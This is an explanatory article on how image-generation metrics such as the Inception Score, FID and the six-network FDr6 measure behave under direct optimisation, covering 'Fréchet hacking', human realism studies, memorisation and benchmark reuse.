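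Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued training with FID alone. The images developed unrealistic artefacts, as did those of Glow, a different kind of generator that never had a discriminator. The researchers suspected that a discriminator learns to recognise such artefacts and penalises them.

Training on FID alone did not always damage the images, though. One experiment trained a finished BigGAN on FID without a discriminator and tracked how 64 images changed. A bird without a beak gained something like one, and a headless dog gained a head, or two heads in some versions. The first term of FID compares averages, so if the generated dogs have too few heads overall, adding a head to any of them brings the average closer to that of the real images. To keep training stable, the experiment changed only the generator's first two layers, which probably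 left it little control over fine pixel patterns.

### How the Fréchet loss works

Even a batch of 1,024 images is too small for a good estimate of FID. When Yang and colleagues trained a good generator on the FID of such batches, its real FID got worse, from 3.31 to 3.84. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had succeeded with smaller batches, but their GANs started from much worse scores and kept their discriminators.

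The Fréchet loss of Yang and colleagues separates the number of images used to estimate the distance from the number used to compute the gradient. In one version, a queue holds the features of about the last 50,000 generated images. Each step adds the features of 1,024 new images, drops the oldest and computes the distance from the whole queue. The gradient flows only through the new images, and the older features count as constants.

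The other version stores no individual features. It keeps a running average m of the features and a running average S of their products, from which the covariance C follows:

m ← β·m + (1 − β)·m_batch

S ← β·S + (1 − β)·S_batch

C = S − m·mᵀ

With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the estimate. The loss is the Fréchet distance between these statistics and those of the real training images, divided by its current value to keep the loss about the same size. Training uses the real images only once, to compute their statistics. Yang and colleagues apply the loss to generators that have finished their ordinary training.

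### A distance averaged over six networks

To check the results, Yang and colleagues needed a measure that did not rely on the Inception network alone. For any feature network, they divide the Fréchet distance between the generated images G and the training set T by the distance between the real validation images V and the same training set:

FDr(G) = FD(G, T) / FD(V, T)

Real validation images therefore score exactly 1. Without this scaling, the distances from different networks would differ by orders of magnitude. FDr6 is the average of the ratio over six networks:

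FDr6 = ( FDr₁ + FDr₂ + … + FDr₆ ) / 6

The six models are Inception, CLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv2 (a newer version of DINO), ConvNeXt and MAE. SigLIP2 was trained much like CLIP, ConvNeXt is a newer image classifier, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

FDr6 is only partly a held-out measure for a generator trained on Inception features, because one of its six parts is the training target. The parts also contribute unequally. For the generator in the main experiments, CLIP and SigLIP2 account for about two-thirds of the total, because generated images are much further from real ones in their features than in Inception's.

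### Mild training on Inception features

The main experiments use pMF-B, a generator with 118 million parameters that makes an ImageNet picture in one step. Yang and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs on Inception features, using different amounts of history:

| Source of the statistics | FID | IS | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the extra training | 3.31 | 254.6 | 13.70 |
| Current batch of 1,024 | 3.84 | 250.9 | 17.06 |
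| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 | 280.0 | 11.89 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 288.3 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 294.4 | 17.67 |
| Running average, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 294.5 | 10.81 |

With the running average, all three measures improved. The Inception network's own ratio fell by 76%, from 1.98 to 0.48. The average ratio over the other five networks fell by only 20%, from 16.0 to 12.9, but the ratio fell for every one of them. Yang and colleagues also found the images better than the original model's, though not necessarily better than those of other generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5. The held-out measures therefore improved, though much less than the target, even though the training followed the gradient of FID for tens of thousands of steps. The small learning rate, 10⁻⁶, probably helped by keeping the weights close to those of a generator that already worked.

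This training also restored variety, unlike strong guidance or truncation. In a longer run of 100 epochs, recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Both ended close to the values for real validation images, 0.66 and 0.75.

The IS rose even though it was not part of the loss. A likely reason is that FID compares the output with ImageNet's training photographs, which have a much higher IS than the original model's output.

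The queue of 500,000 gave almost the same IS as the running average and a much better FID than the original model. However, its FDr6 was worse than the original's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to old features, which come from earlier versions of the generator. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because the mean age of the features is about 1,000 steps in the running average and only about 250 in that queue.

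### Turning slow generators into fast ones

FID and FDr6 conflicted more seriously when the generator had more to learn. JiT normally removes noise in 50 steps, evaluating its network up to 200 times per image. Yang and colleagues instead ran the network once on pure noise and used its first estimate of the clean image as the final output. Before further training, this produced no sensible images. The middle-sized model had an FID of 291.59, an IS of 2.0 and an FDr6 of 214.75.

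They then trained the one-step versions for 100 epochs, either on Inception features alone or on the features of SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together:

| Model | FID, original with many steps | FID, one step, Inception only | FDr6, original with many steps | FDr6, one step, Inception only | FDr6, one step, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B (131 million parameters) | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 | 5.53 |
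| JiT-L (459 million) | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 | 3.24 |
| JiT-H (953 million) | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |

At every model size, the fast version trained on Inception features has a far better FID than the slow original but a worse FDr6, by 44% for the smallest model. Yang and colleagues saw artefacts in some of the fast version's images.

In a shorter run with JiT-L, the other networks' ratios moved in different directions. MAE's almost doubled, from 8.07 to 15.28, and those of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 also rose. ConvNeXt's fell from 3.49 to 2.57, and CLIP's hardly changed.

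The training started from one-step versions of these generators that could not produce recognisable images, so it would be misleading to say that it made them worse. Most of the training improved every measure, but FID ended up better than the original model's while FDr6 remained worse. Testing whether further optimisation does harm requires comparing measures within a single run. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this while training JiT-B on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the targeted Inception ratio improved, falling by another 29.4%, while the held-out CLIP ratio worsened, rising by 8.5%.

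They call this effect "Fréchet hacking" and also produced it without retraining a generator. They left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although it was plainly visible. Attacks that alter each image separately can lower FID much further, but a generator could easily learn to add a fixed pattern by itself.

### Pushing the Inception Score to 660

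Yang and colleagues also tested the IS itself as a training target. They kept a queue of past images, as they did for FID, and trained pMF-B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 100 times their usual rate.

| pMF-B | IS | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 254.6 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Mild training on FID | 294.5 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Stress test | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |
| Real validation images | 232.2 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

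The pictures had clear artefacts and unnatural colours. FDr6 was 3.7 times as high as for the original model, but FID was better. A team that checked both Inception-based scores would therefore have preferred the damaged model. In early experiments, Yang and colleagues repeatedly saw poor-looking models reach an IS between 500 and 900 with an FID between 0.9 and 2.1, which is partly why they developed FDr6.

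If the labels are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, an IS of 660 means an average label entropy of about 0.42, down from 1.37 for the original model. The classifier became much more certain as the pictures got worse, which is close to what Salimans and colleagues predicted in 2016. Nobody checked whether people would give these pictures the same labels, so the result doesn't fully confirm the prediction. The output was also still far from noise, since its FDr6 of 50.66 is well below the 214.75 of the untrained one-step JiT-L.

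The test does not fully establish the cause. The paper does not give the exact loss, and the good FID suggests that the loss included FID. It also reports no run that optimises the IS at the usual learning rate, so the large steps may account for some of the damage. At the usual rate, the IS might improve for a while along with real quality, as FID did.

### Training on other networks

The Fréchet loss works with any feature network. Yang and colleagues repeated the 50-epoch experiment on pMF-B with several of them. CLIP took no part in the training, so its ratio is a held-out measure in every row:

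| Network used in the loss | FID | IS | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 254.6 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 294.5 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 281.0 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347.1 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 344.0 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 399.4 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 307.5 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
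| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 307.8 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features gave the best FID but the smallest improvement in CLIP's ratio. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID, but it halved CLIP's ratio and raised the IS to 399.4. Yang and colleagues thought the models trained on the newer networks drew objects with better structure than the model with the best FID. If they are right, the IS improved here as the images did, while FID got worse. However, the IS was also highest for the ruined pictures in the stress test. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned in similar ways, so they may agree partly because they miss the same flaws.

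Putting all three networks in the loss removed most of the conflict. FID stayed below 1, and CLIP's ratio fell further than with any single network. Training the largest pMF model this way for 100 epochs lowered its FDr6 from 6.87 to 1.89.

But that loss contains three of the six networks in FDr6, so half of the measure is also a training target. For the largest model, the Inception and MAE ratios are 0.46 and 0.35, better than those of real validation images, while the CLIP ratio is still 5.77. The average over the three networks not in the loss fell from 6.09 to 2.69, which is a large improvement but smaller than the one in FDr6.

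Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They write that some faults in generated images probably go undetected by every network they tried, and that FDr6 still reduces each set of images to an average and a covariance. They ran a human preference study partly to check that they had not found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

### Follow-up work since the summer of 2026

Gao and colleagues responded to Fréchet hacking by bringing back an opponent for the generator. They added a fourth network to the three fixed ones, and it keeps learning features in which real and generated images differ. This network could inflate the measured difference by multiplying all its features by a large number, so they rescale the features until those of real images have a standard spread. Without this step, training JiT-B gave an FID of 10.69 and an FDr6 of 58.50. With it, FID improved to 0.79,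 from 1.00 with the ordinary Fréchet loss, and the average over the three unused networks improved from 8.45 to 6.03. A fixed copy of the fourth network made every measure worse, so the gain came from its continued learning. This fits Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's guess about the discriminator. However, a standard discriminator that judges small patches of the image improved FID to 0.90 but worsened the unused networks' average to 8.90.

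*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changed the statistic instead. Its method, MGFlow, sorts the features into clusters and matches the average and covariance of each cluster separately. In a ten-epoch test on Inception features alone, the paper's rerun of the Fréchet loss lowered pMF-B's FDr6 slightly, from 13.70 to 13.05, while MGFlow with 16 clusters lowered it to 11.32. Comparing the same features in more detail helped under other networks too, which suggests that some of the trouble with FID as a target comes from its crude summary of the features rather than from the Inception network.

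They also compared methods on the largest pMF model, taking their rivals' scores from the original papers. One rival comes from *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (2026), and the table shows the version of it with the better FDr6. All the methods trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE:

| Method | FID | FDr6 | Average over the three unused networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.29 | 6.87 | 6.09 |
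| AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |
| Fréchet loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Amortized moment matching | 0.85 | 1.75 | 2.30 |
| MGFlow, score-based version | 1.07 | 1.45 | 1.88 |
| MGFlow, transport version | 1.09 | 1.50 | 2.05 |

Every method beats the original model on every measure. Among the five trained models, though, FID and the networks that no method trained on give different rankings for eight of the ten possible pairs. A team choosing by FID would reject both versions of MGFlow, which do best on those networks.

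Other researchers are already extending the loss. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) applies it to medical images, and *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) applies it to the decoder, the part of some generators that turns a compressed image into pixels. In 2020, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj asked that papers label any model trained on FID, so that readers would not compare it directly with models that were only evaluated with FID.

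Zhang and colleagues also tested one-step versions of FLUX.2 [klein], a text-to-image model that normally takes four steps. PickScore, which predicts people's preferences between images, was 21.85 for the original model, 21.62 after training with the Fréchet loss and 21.98 with MGFlow. On GenEval, which tests whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for, the scores were 0.794, 0.802 and 0.900, in the same order. MGFlow's gain over the original is small on PickScore, which is the fairer check because the reference images for MGFlow's training included some from GenEval.

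## A decade of field-wide selection on the same network

The field has been selecting on the Inception network since 2016, far longer than the few weeks or months a single team spends tuning by a score or training on it. Yang and colleagues describe researchers as having collectively performed "gradient descent" on FID, though only indirectly, because they used the metric to evaluate finished models. A team typically starts from a published design with a good score, changes something, and publishes the result if the score improves. Each round therefore begins with earlier winners. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of selection to breed images that fooled a classifier, without using its gradient. Barratt and Sharma predicted in 2018 that rewarding high Inception Scores in this way for long enough would push generators towards adversarial examples.

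### Scores from 2016 to 2026

The next table shows some milestones. The latest CIFAR-10 figures come from *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), a paper on a one-step image generator. The reference score of real photographs varies with the image size and the version of the network.

| Year | Generator | Dataset | IS | IS of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GAN by Salimans and colleagues, with class labels | CIFAR-10 | 8.09 | 11.24 |
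| 2017 | Progressive GAN | CIFAR-10 | 8.80 | 11.24 |
| 2026 | Recent one-step generators | CIFAR-10 | 10.01 to 10.26 | 9.74 to 11.24 |
| 2018 | Best before BigGAN | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 52.5 | 166 |
| 2018 | BigGAN | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 166.5 | 166 |
| 2022 | Diffusion model with very strong guidance | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 421 | 166 |
| 2026 | PixNerd-XL | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 318.8 | 232.2 |

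On CIFAR-10, scores have approached those of real photographs but have not clearly exceeded them. Whether a score of 10.26 is above or below that of real photographs depends on which version of the Inception network is used. On ImageNet, Brock and colleagues matched the score of real validation photographs in 2018 by choosing the truncation threshold. Later generators exceeded that score, largely through guidance.

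Barratt and Sharma suggested that the score of a validation set is in some sense an upper bound for a generator. ImageNet generators have scored above it, but the bound was never strict. The Inception network labels ImageNet's training photographs more confidently than its validation photographs, and the training photographs score about 332 at 256 pixels. Generators learn from these training photographs, and PixNerd-XL still scores below 332.

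The scores are also far from what direct optimisation can reach. Assuming the labels are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, the average label entropy per image is 1.46 for real validation photographs and 1.14 for PixNerd-XL, but about 0.42 in Yang and colleagues' stress test.

Better images would raise the scores, but so would three other things. Generators may produce a narrower range of images, leaving out the unusual members of each class that are hard for the classifier to label. They may exploit the classifier's errors, as Barratt and Sharma predicted. Or researchers may have fitted their methods to one benchmark by constantly reusing it, so that the methods would do less well on new photographs of the same kind.

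These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results on other tests. If the images are better, people and unrelated networks should also rate them higher. If the generators produce a narrower range of images, recall should fall. If they exploit the classifier, their advantage should shrink when a person or another network judges the images. If the advantage comes from reusing the same photographs, it should shrink when new ones replace them, even with the same network.

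### Generators that outscore real photographs

Yang and colleagues collected 50,000 images from each of 21 existing ImageNet generators and scored them all in one pipeline. They used coding agents to run most of the official code and checked the samples by hand. One generator appears twice, with one and with two steps, which makes 22 results. The table shows seven of them:

| Images | IS | FID | FDr6 | Precision | Recall |
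|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 256.7 | 2.12 | 8.44 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| RAE-XL | 261.0 | 1.16 | 3.26 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| BAR-L | 281.9 | 1.01 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| REPA-E | 298.3 | 1.17 | 3.04 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Drift-L, pixel version | 305.8 | 1.43 | 10.51 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| DDT-XL | 309.3 | 1.26 | 5.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| PixNerd-XL | 318.8 | 2.10 | 5.01 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

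All 22 results have a higher IS than real validation photographs, and 12 have a lower FID. But the lowest FDr6, the scaled distance averaged over six networks, is 3.04. By this average, even the best generator is about three times as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs are.

FID is still useful for comparing the generators. Over the 22 results, its rank correlation with FDr6 is about 0.65, where 1 would mean that they order the generators identically. The IS has a rank correlation with FDr6 of only about 0.36. The pixel version of Drift-L, a one-step generator, beats real photographs on both Inception-based scores but has the third-worst FDr6, as would be expected if it were exploiting the Inception network.

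FDr6 also has a bias. Six of the generators, including RAE-XL, REPA-E and DDT-XL, learned partly from the features of another pre-trained network, usually DINOv2. DINOv2 is also one of the six networks in FDr6, so these generators may benefit from the same kind of leak Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described for FID.

Less varied output explains part of the high Inception Scores. All 22 results have higher precision than real photographs, and 18 have lower recall. But DDT-XL has an IS of 309 with the same recall as real photographs, so lost variety is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers usually compute precision and recall from Inception features too, so they are a weak check on the score.

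Yang and colleagues also had people compare two unlabelled grids, each with nine images from the same ImageNet class, and choose the one with higher visual fidelity or declare a tie. Some trials compared generated images with real validation photographs, and people preferred the photographs to the output of all three generators tested. The largest pMF model, after training with the Fréchet loss on three networks, came closest. Its IS of 310 and FID of 0.77 are both better than the photographs' scores.

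The study had only 17 participants, who cast 2,929 votes, an average of 172 each, and votes from the same person are not independent. The votes covered six pairings, including comparisons of generators before and after the extra training, so each pairing had about 490 votes if they were split evenly. The team was testing its own method, and it ran every generator at the settings with the best FID. It is also unclear whether people preferred real photographs because the generated images contained ordinary mistakes, such as a badly drawn paw, or errors that exploit a classifier.

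### Which generators fooled people

Stein and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2023, with 1,036 participants and about 207,000 answers on 41 generators. Each participant saw images from one generator mixed with an equal number of real ones and judged whether each image was real or fake. Participants judged 40 practice images and then 200 test images, with the right answer shown each time. At least 25 people judged each generator's images. The researchers measured the error rate, which would be 50% if people were guessing.

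The paid participants were college-educated and fluent in English, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They judged only realism, since someone who sees one image at a time can't tell how varied the whole set is.

The table shows seven of the 11 ImageNet generators. The DINOv2 distance is the Fréchet distance with DINOv2's features in place of Inception's.

| Generator | Type | FID | DINOv2 distance | People's error rate |
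|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 79 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 228 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 112 | 30.9% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 401 | 15.8% |
| ADM, no guidance | Diffusion | 11.84 | 203 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 99 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID and the lowest error rate of the 11 models. Its FID was almost the same as DiT-XL/2's, but the gap between their error rates was more than six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. People also found diffusion models the most realistic type on CIFAR-10 and on bedroom photographs. On faces, diffusion models and GANs did about equally well. Stein and colleagues conclude that scoring with the Inception network is unfair to diffusion models.

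This unfairness may arise partly because FID overrates certain GANs. StyleGAN-XL and Projected GAN both trained against networks that had learned ImageNet's classes. On faces, Projected GAN and another GAN, InsGen, both had an FID of 3.46, but people's error rate was 12.0% for Projected GAN and 25.5% for InsGen.

Stein and colleagues computed 17 metrics and, outside CIFAR-10, found no strong correlation between people's error rates and any common metric based on Inception features, including the IS. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlations for nearly the same set of generators. A good distance metric would have a correlation with error rates close to −1, because generators whose images are closer to real ones should fool people more often.

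| Dataset | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | +0.37 | −0.76 |
| Bedrooms | −0.15 | −0.93 |
| Faces | −0.61 | −0.50 |

The positive correlation for ImageNet depends on one model, DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance, which Stein and colleagues included to see how the metrics would score realistic images with little variety. Without it, the correlation is about −0.03. Leaving out StyleGAN-XL as well gives −0.26, which has the right sign but is still weak. The correlation for faces also depends heavily on one model, a poor generator with an FID of 34.9. Without that model, the correlation weakens from −0.61 to about −0.23.

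The choice of models may also make FID look less useful than it is. Stein and colleagues included the leading models by FID and ran nearly all of them at the checkpoint and settings with the lowest FID. When every team has already minimised a score, the remaining differences are small, and error makes up a larger share of them. The mild, regressional form of Goodhart's law would produce a weak correlation among such models. FID did much better on CIFAR-10, where the models' scores ranged from 1.8 to 48.

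The study also compared models with and without guidance. Classifier guidance improved ADM's FID from 11.84 to 5.58, but people's error rate went from 26.6% to 24.8%, a change within the margin of error. Strong classifier-free guidance worsened DiT-XL/2's FID from 2.80 to 17.24, while the error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, a difference of about two standard errors.

Strong guidance had reduced variety, as FID indicated. Stein and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. With DINOv2 features, 100 real photographs of one class scored 15.9 on average, while DiT-XL/2 scored 14.2 with its normal guidance and 5.6 with strong guidance.

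The result reversed when they used Inception features and scored all the classes together. The strongly guided images scored 130, while the normally guided images and the real photographs each scored 89. Guidance makes classes easier to tell apart, and a score based on Inception features counts that separation as variety.

### Scores that a copy can win

Neither the IS nor FID checks whether a picture is new. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and compared it with simply replaying the training photographs:

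| Measure | WGAN-GP | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| IS (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training photographs | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against unseen photographs | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence against unseen photographs (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The copies do much better on both scores, even when FID uses photographs that were not in the training set. They do worse only on the CNN divergence, for which the team trains a new network to tell generated images from real ones. That network trains on about 25 million generated images, enough to learn to recognise the repeated ones.

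Gulrajani and colleagues then asked how few photographs a copier would need to beat a GAN. On ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels, it needed only 32 under the IS and 1,024 under FID, but more than a million under the CNN divergence. So few are enough under the IS because a set of 32 images can score as high as 32.

They argue that, in general, a measure that needs only a small sample can't detect when a generator is drawing from a small set of stored images. Suppose m images are enough to estimate a measure accurately, and a generator has stored m² good images. A random sample of m stored images contains only about half a repeated pair on average, so it looks much like a sample from a generator that never repeats an image.

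The CNN divergence is not neutral either. It works much like a GAN's discriminator, and Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may be why it ranked the GAN ahead of two other types of generator.

Copying training photographs probably explains little of the progress on ImageNet. Stein and colleagues searched the output of all 41 generators for near-exact copies and found some from most of the CIFAR-10 models. They found no conclusive case on ImageNet, where fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images closely resembled a particular training photograph.

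There is some evidence of the kind of drift Barratt and Sharma predicted. A 2017 analysis by Shu and colleagues suggested that AC-GAN's higher IS may come from where its samples fall relative to the decision boundary of the classifier that helps train it, rather than from better images. Gulrajani and colleagues cite this as a case of a technique accidentally overfitting to the score.

### Reusing one benchmark

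Test data give an unbiased estimate of a model's performance only if nobody used them to build the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that reusing test data invalidates this statistical guarantee in principle. Researchers have reused CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for many years to test both image classifiers and generators.

Early evidence suggested that reusing test data makes scores less reliable. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle competitions, where teams can submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Comparing those scores with results on data used only once frequently revealed significant overfitting.

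Later, larger studies found much less overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell, as it would if the classifiers had overfit to the old test. But each percentage point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one, and recent classifiers, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old photographs, lost the least. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to the new photographs being slightly harder.

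Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, examined a large number of Kaggle competitions. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), public leaderboards predicted the ranking on private data remarkably well, even with thousands of teams. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that Roelofs and colleagues found little substantial overfitting. It also analyzes individual hyperparameter searches, where tuning can select settings that score better in validation but do worse on new data. About 60% of these searches showed no such effect.

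These findings make it less likely that image generators owe their scores to the reuse of particular photographs, but they don't show that the scores measure the right thing. A classifier's accuracy measures how often its answers match labels that people have checked, which is close to what researchers want to know, so new photographs with new labels would expose a classifier that only suited the old ones. A similar test for generators would recompute FID against new photographs, but it would still use the Inception network, with all its errors.

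The Inception Score doesn't use real photographs, and researchers can generate new images for each evaluation, so they reuse only the Inception network. Overfitting to the IS therefore means suiting that network, which testing on new images can't reveal. The equivalent of Recht and colleagues' experiment with new test sets is to replace the network, as Stein and colleagues did. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed in Recht and colleagues' experiment, but the ranking of ImageNet generators changed a great deal when Stein and colleagues replaced the network.

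### Evidence that the selection worked

Generators have still improved a great deal by measures that nobody was selecting on. DINOv2 came out in 2023, after all the ImageNet generators in Stein and colleagues' study, so none of them could have been selected on it. From BigGAN in 2018 to DiT-XL/2 in 2022, FID fell from 7.9 to 2.8, and the DINOv2 distance fell from 401 to 79, compared with 21 for real validation photographs. People's error rate in telling generated images from real ones rose from 15.8% to 28.6%.

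The change on CIFAR-10 is even clearer. People's error rate was 17.0% for WGAN-GP, a 2017 method, and 43.6% for PFGM++, a 2023 model related to diffusion. Guessing would give 50%. If the field had been drifting towards adversarial examples, the error rate would have fallen. These results contradict the strong form of Barratt and Sharma's prediction, at least up to 2023.

Image generators improved over the decade, but the Inception-based scores may not deserve the credit. Over the same years, researchers built larger models, used more computation and switched from GANs to diffusion. No comparable field chose its models by another measure, so the effect of the scores can't be isolated. Selection by FID also favoured StyleGAN-XL, which people found no more realistic than the much older BigGAN.

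In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend FID as a reproducible baseline where human studies are impractical. They averaged the outputs of several diffusion models, which usually lowered the loss the models were trained on but improved FID little or not at all. Without a common measure of the finished images, the lower loss could have been mistaken for an improvement in the images.

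A team could afford a human study of the model it publishes, but not of every checkpoint it compares during tuning. Stein and colleagues paid a median of £7.60 an hour for a test that took about 15 minutes, so 25 participants cost a little under £50 per generator, before platform fees.

### Proposals to replace the scores

In 2023, Stein and colleagues called on researchers to remove the Inception network from all image metrics. Three years later, many papers still rely on it. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports a new state-of-the-art FID of 1.29 for one-step ImageNet generation, which is better than the FID of real validation photographs.

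The IS has fallen further out of favour than FID. *Continuous Adversarial MeanFlow for Few-Step Generative Adaptation from Any Parameterization* (2026) reports it only in an appendix and recommends treating it as a supporting metric, because it gives higher scores to images like those in ImageNet.

Other recent work warns against relying on FID alone. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found that optimising FID can lower the IS, two scores based on text prompts, and perceptual quality. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) traces part of the problem to the real photographs used for comparison. When those photographs are very diverse, FID can get worse as the generated images get better.

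Ristori and colleagues propose a score that needs no pre-trained network. They train a new classifier for each generator on 45,000 real and 45,000 generated images, then combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influence its decisions. The score's correlation with people's error rates ranges from −0.69 on ImageNet to −0.96 on bedrooms. It is the only score they compare whose correlation is statistically significant on all four datasets, but the DINOv2 distance does better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ristori and colleagues also relied on the human judgements from 2023, and no newer study of that size seems to exist.

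Their classifiers provide another clue about the drift. A classifier trained to recognise one generator's images usually labelled images from other generators as real. If all generators had moved towards the same flaws in the Inception network, a classifier that learned to spot traces of those flaws in one generator's images should often have spotted them in others. But this evidence is indirect, because each classifier may have relied on whatever trace was easiest to find, such as a pattern left by one generator's layers.

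Some researchers have started reporting FDr6 alongside FID. *FeaTok* (2026), a paper on compressing images for generators, reports both and cautions against reading a small gain in FID as a clear improvement. It also follows the common practice of using different sampling settings for the two metrics.
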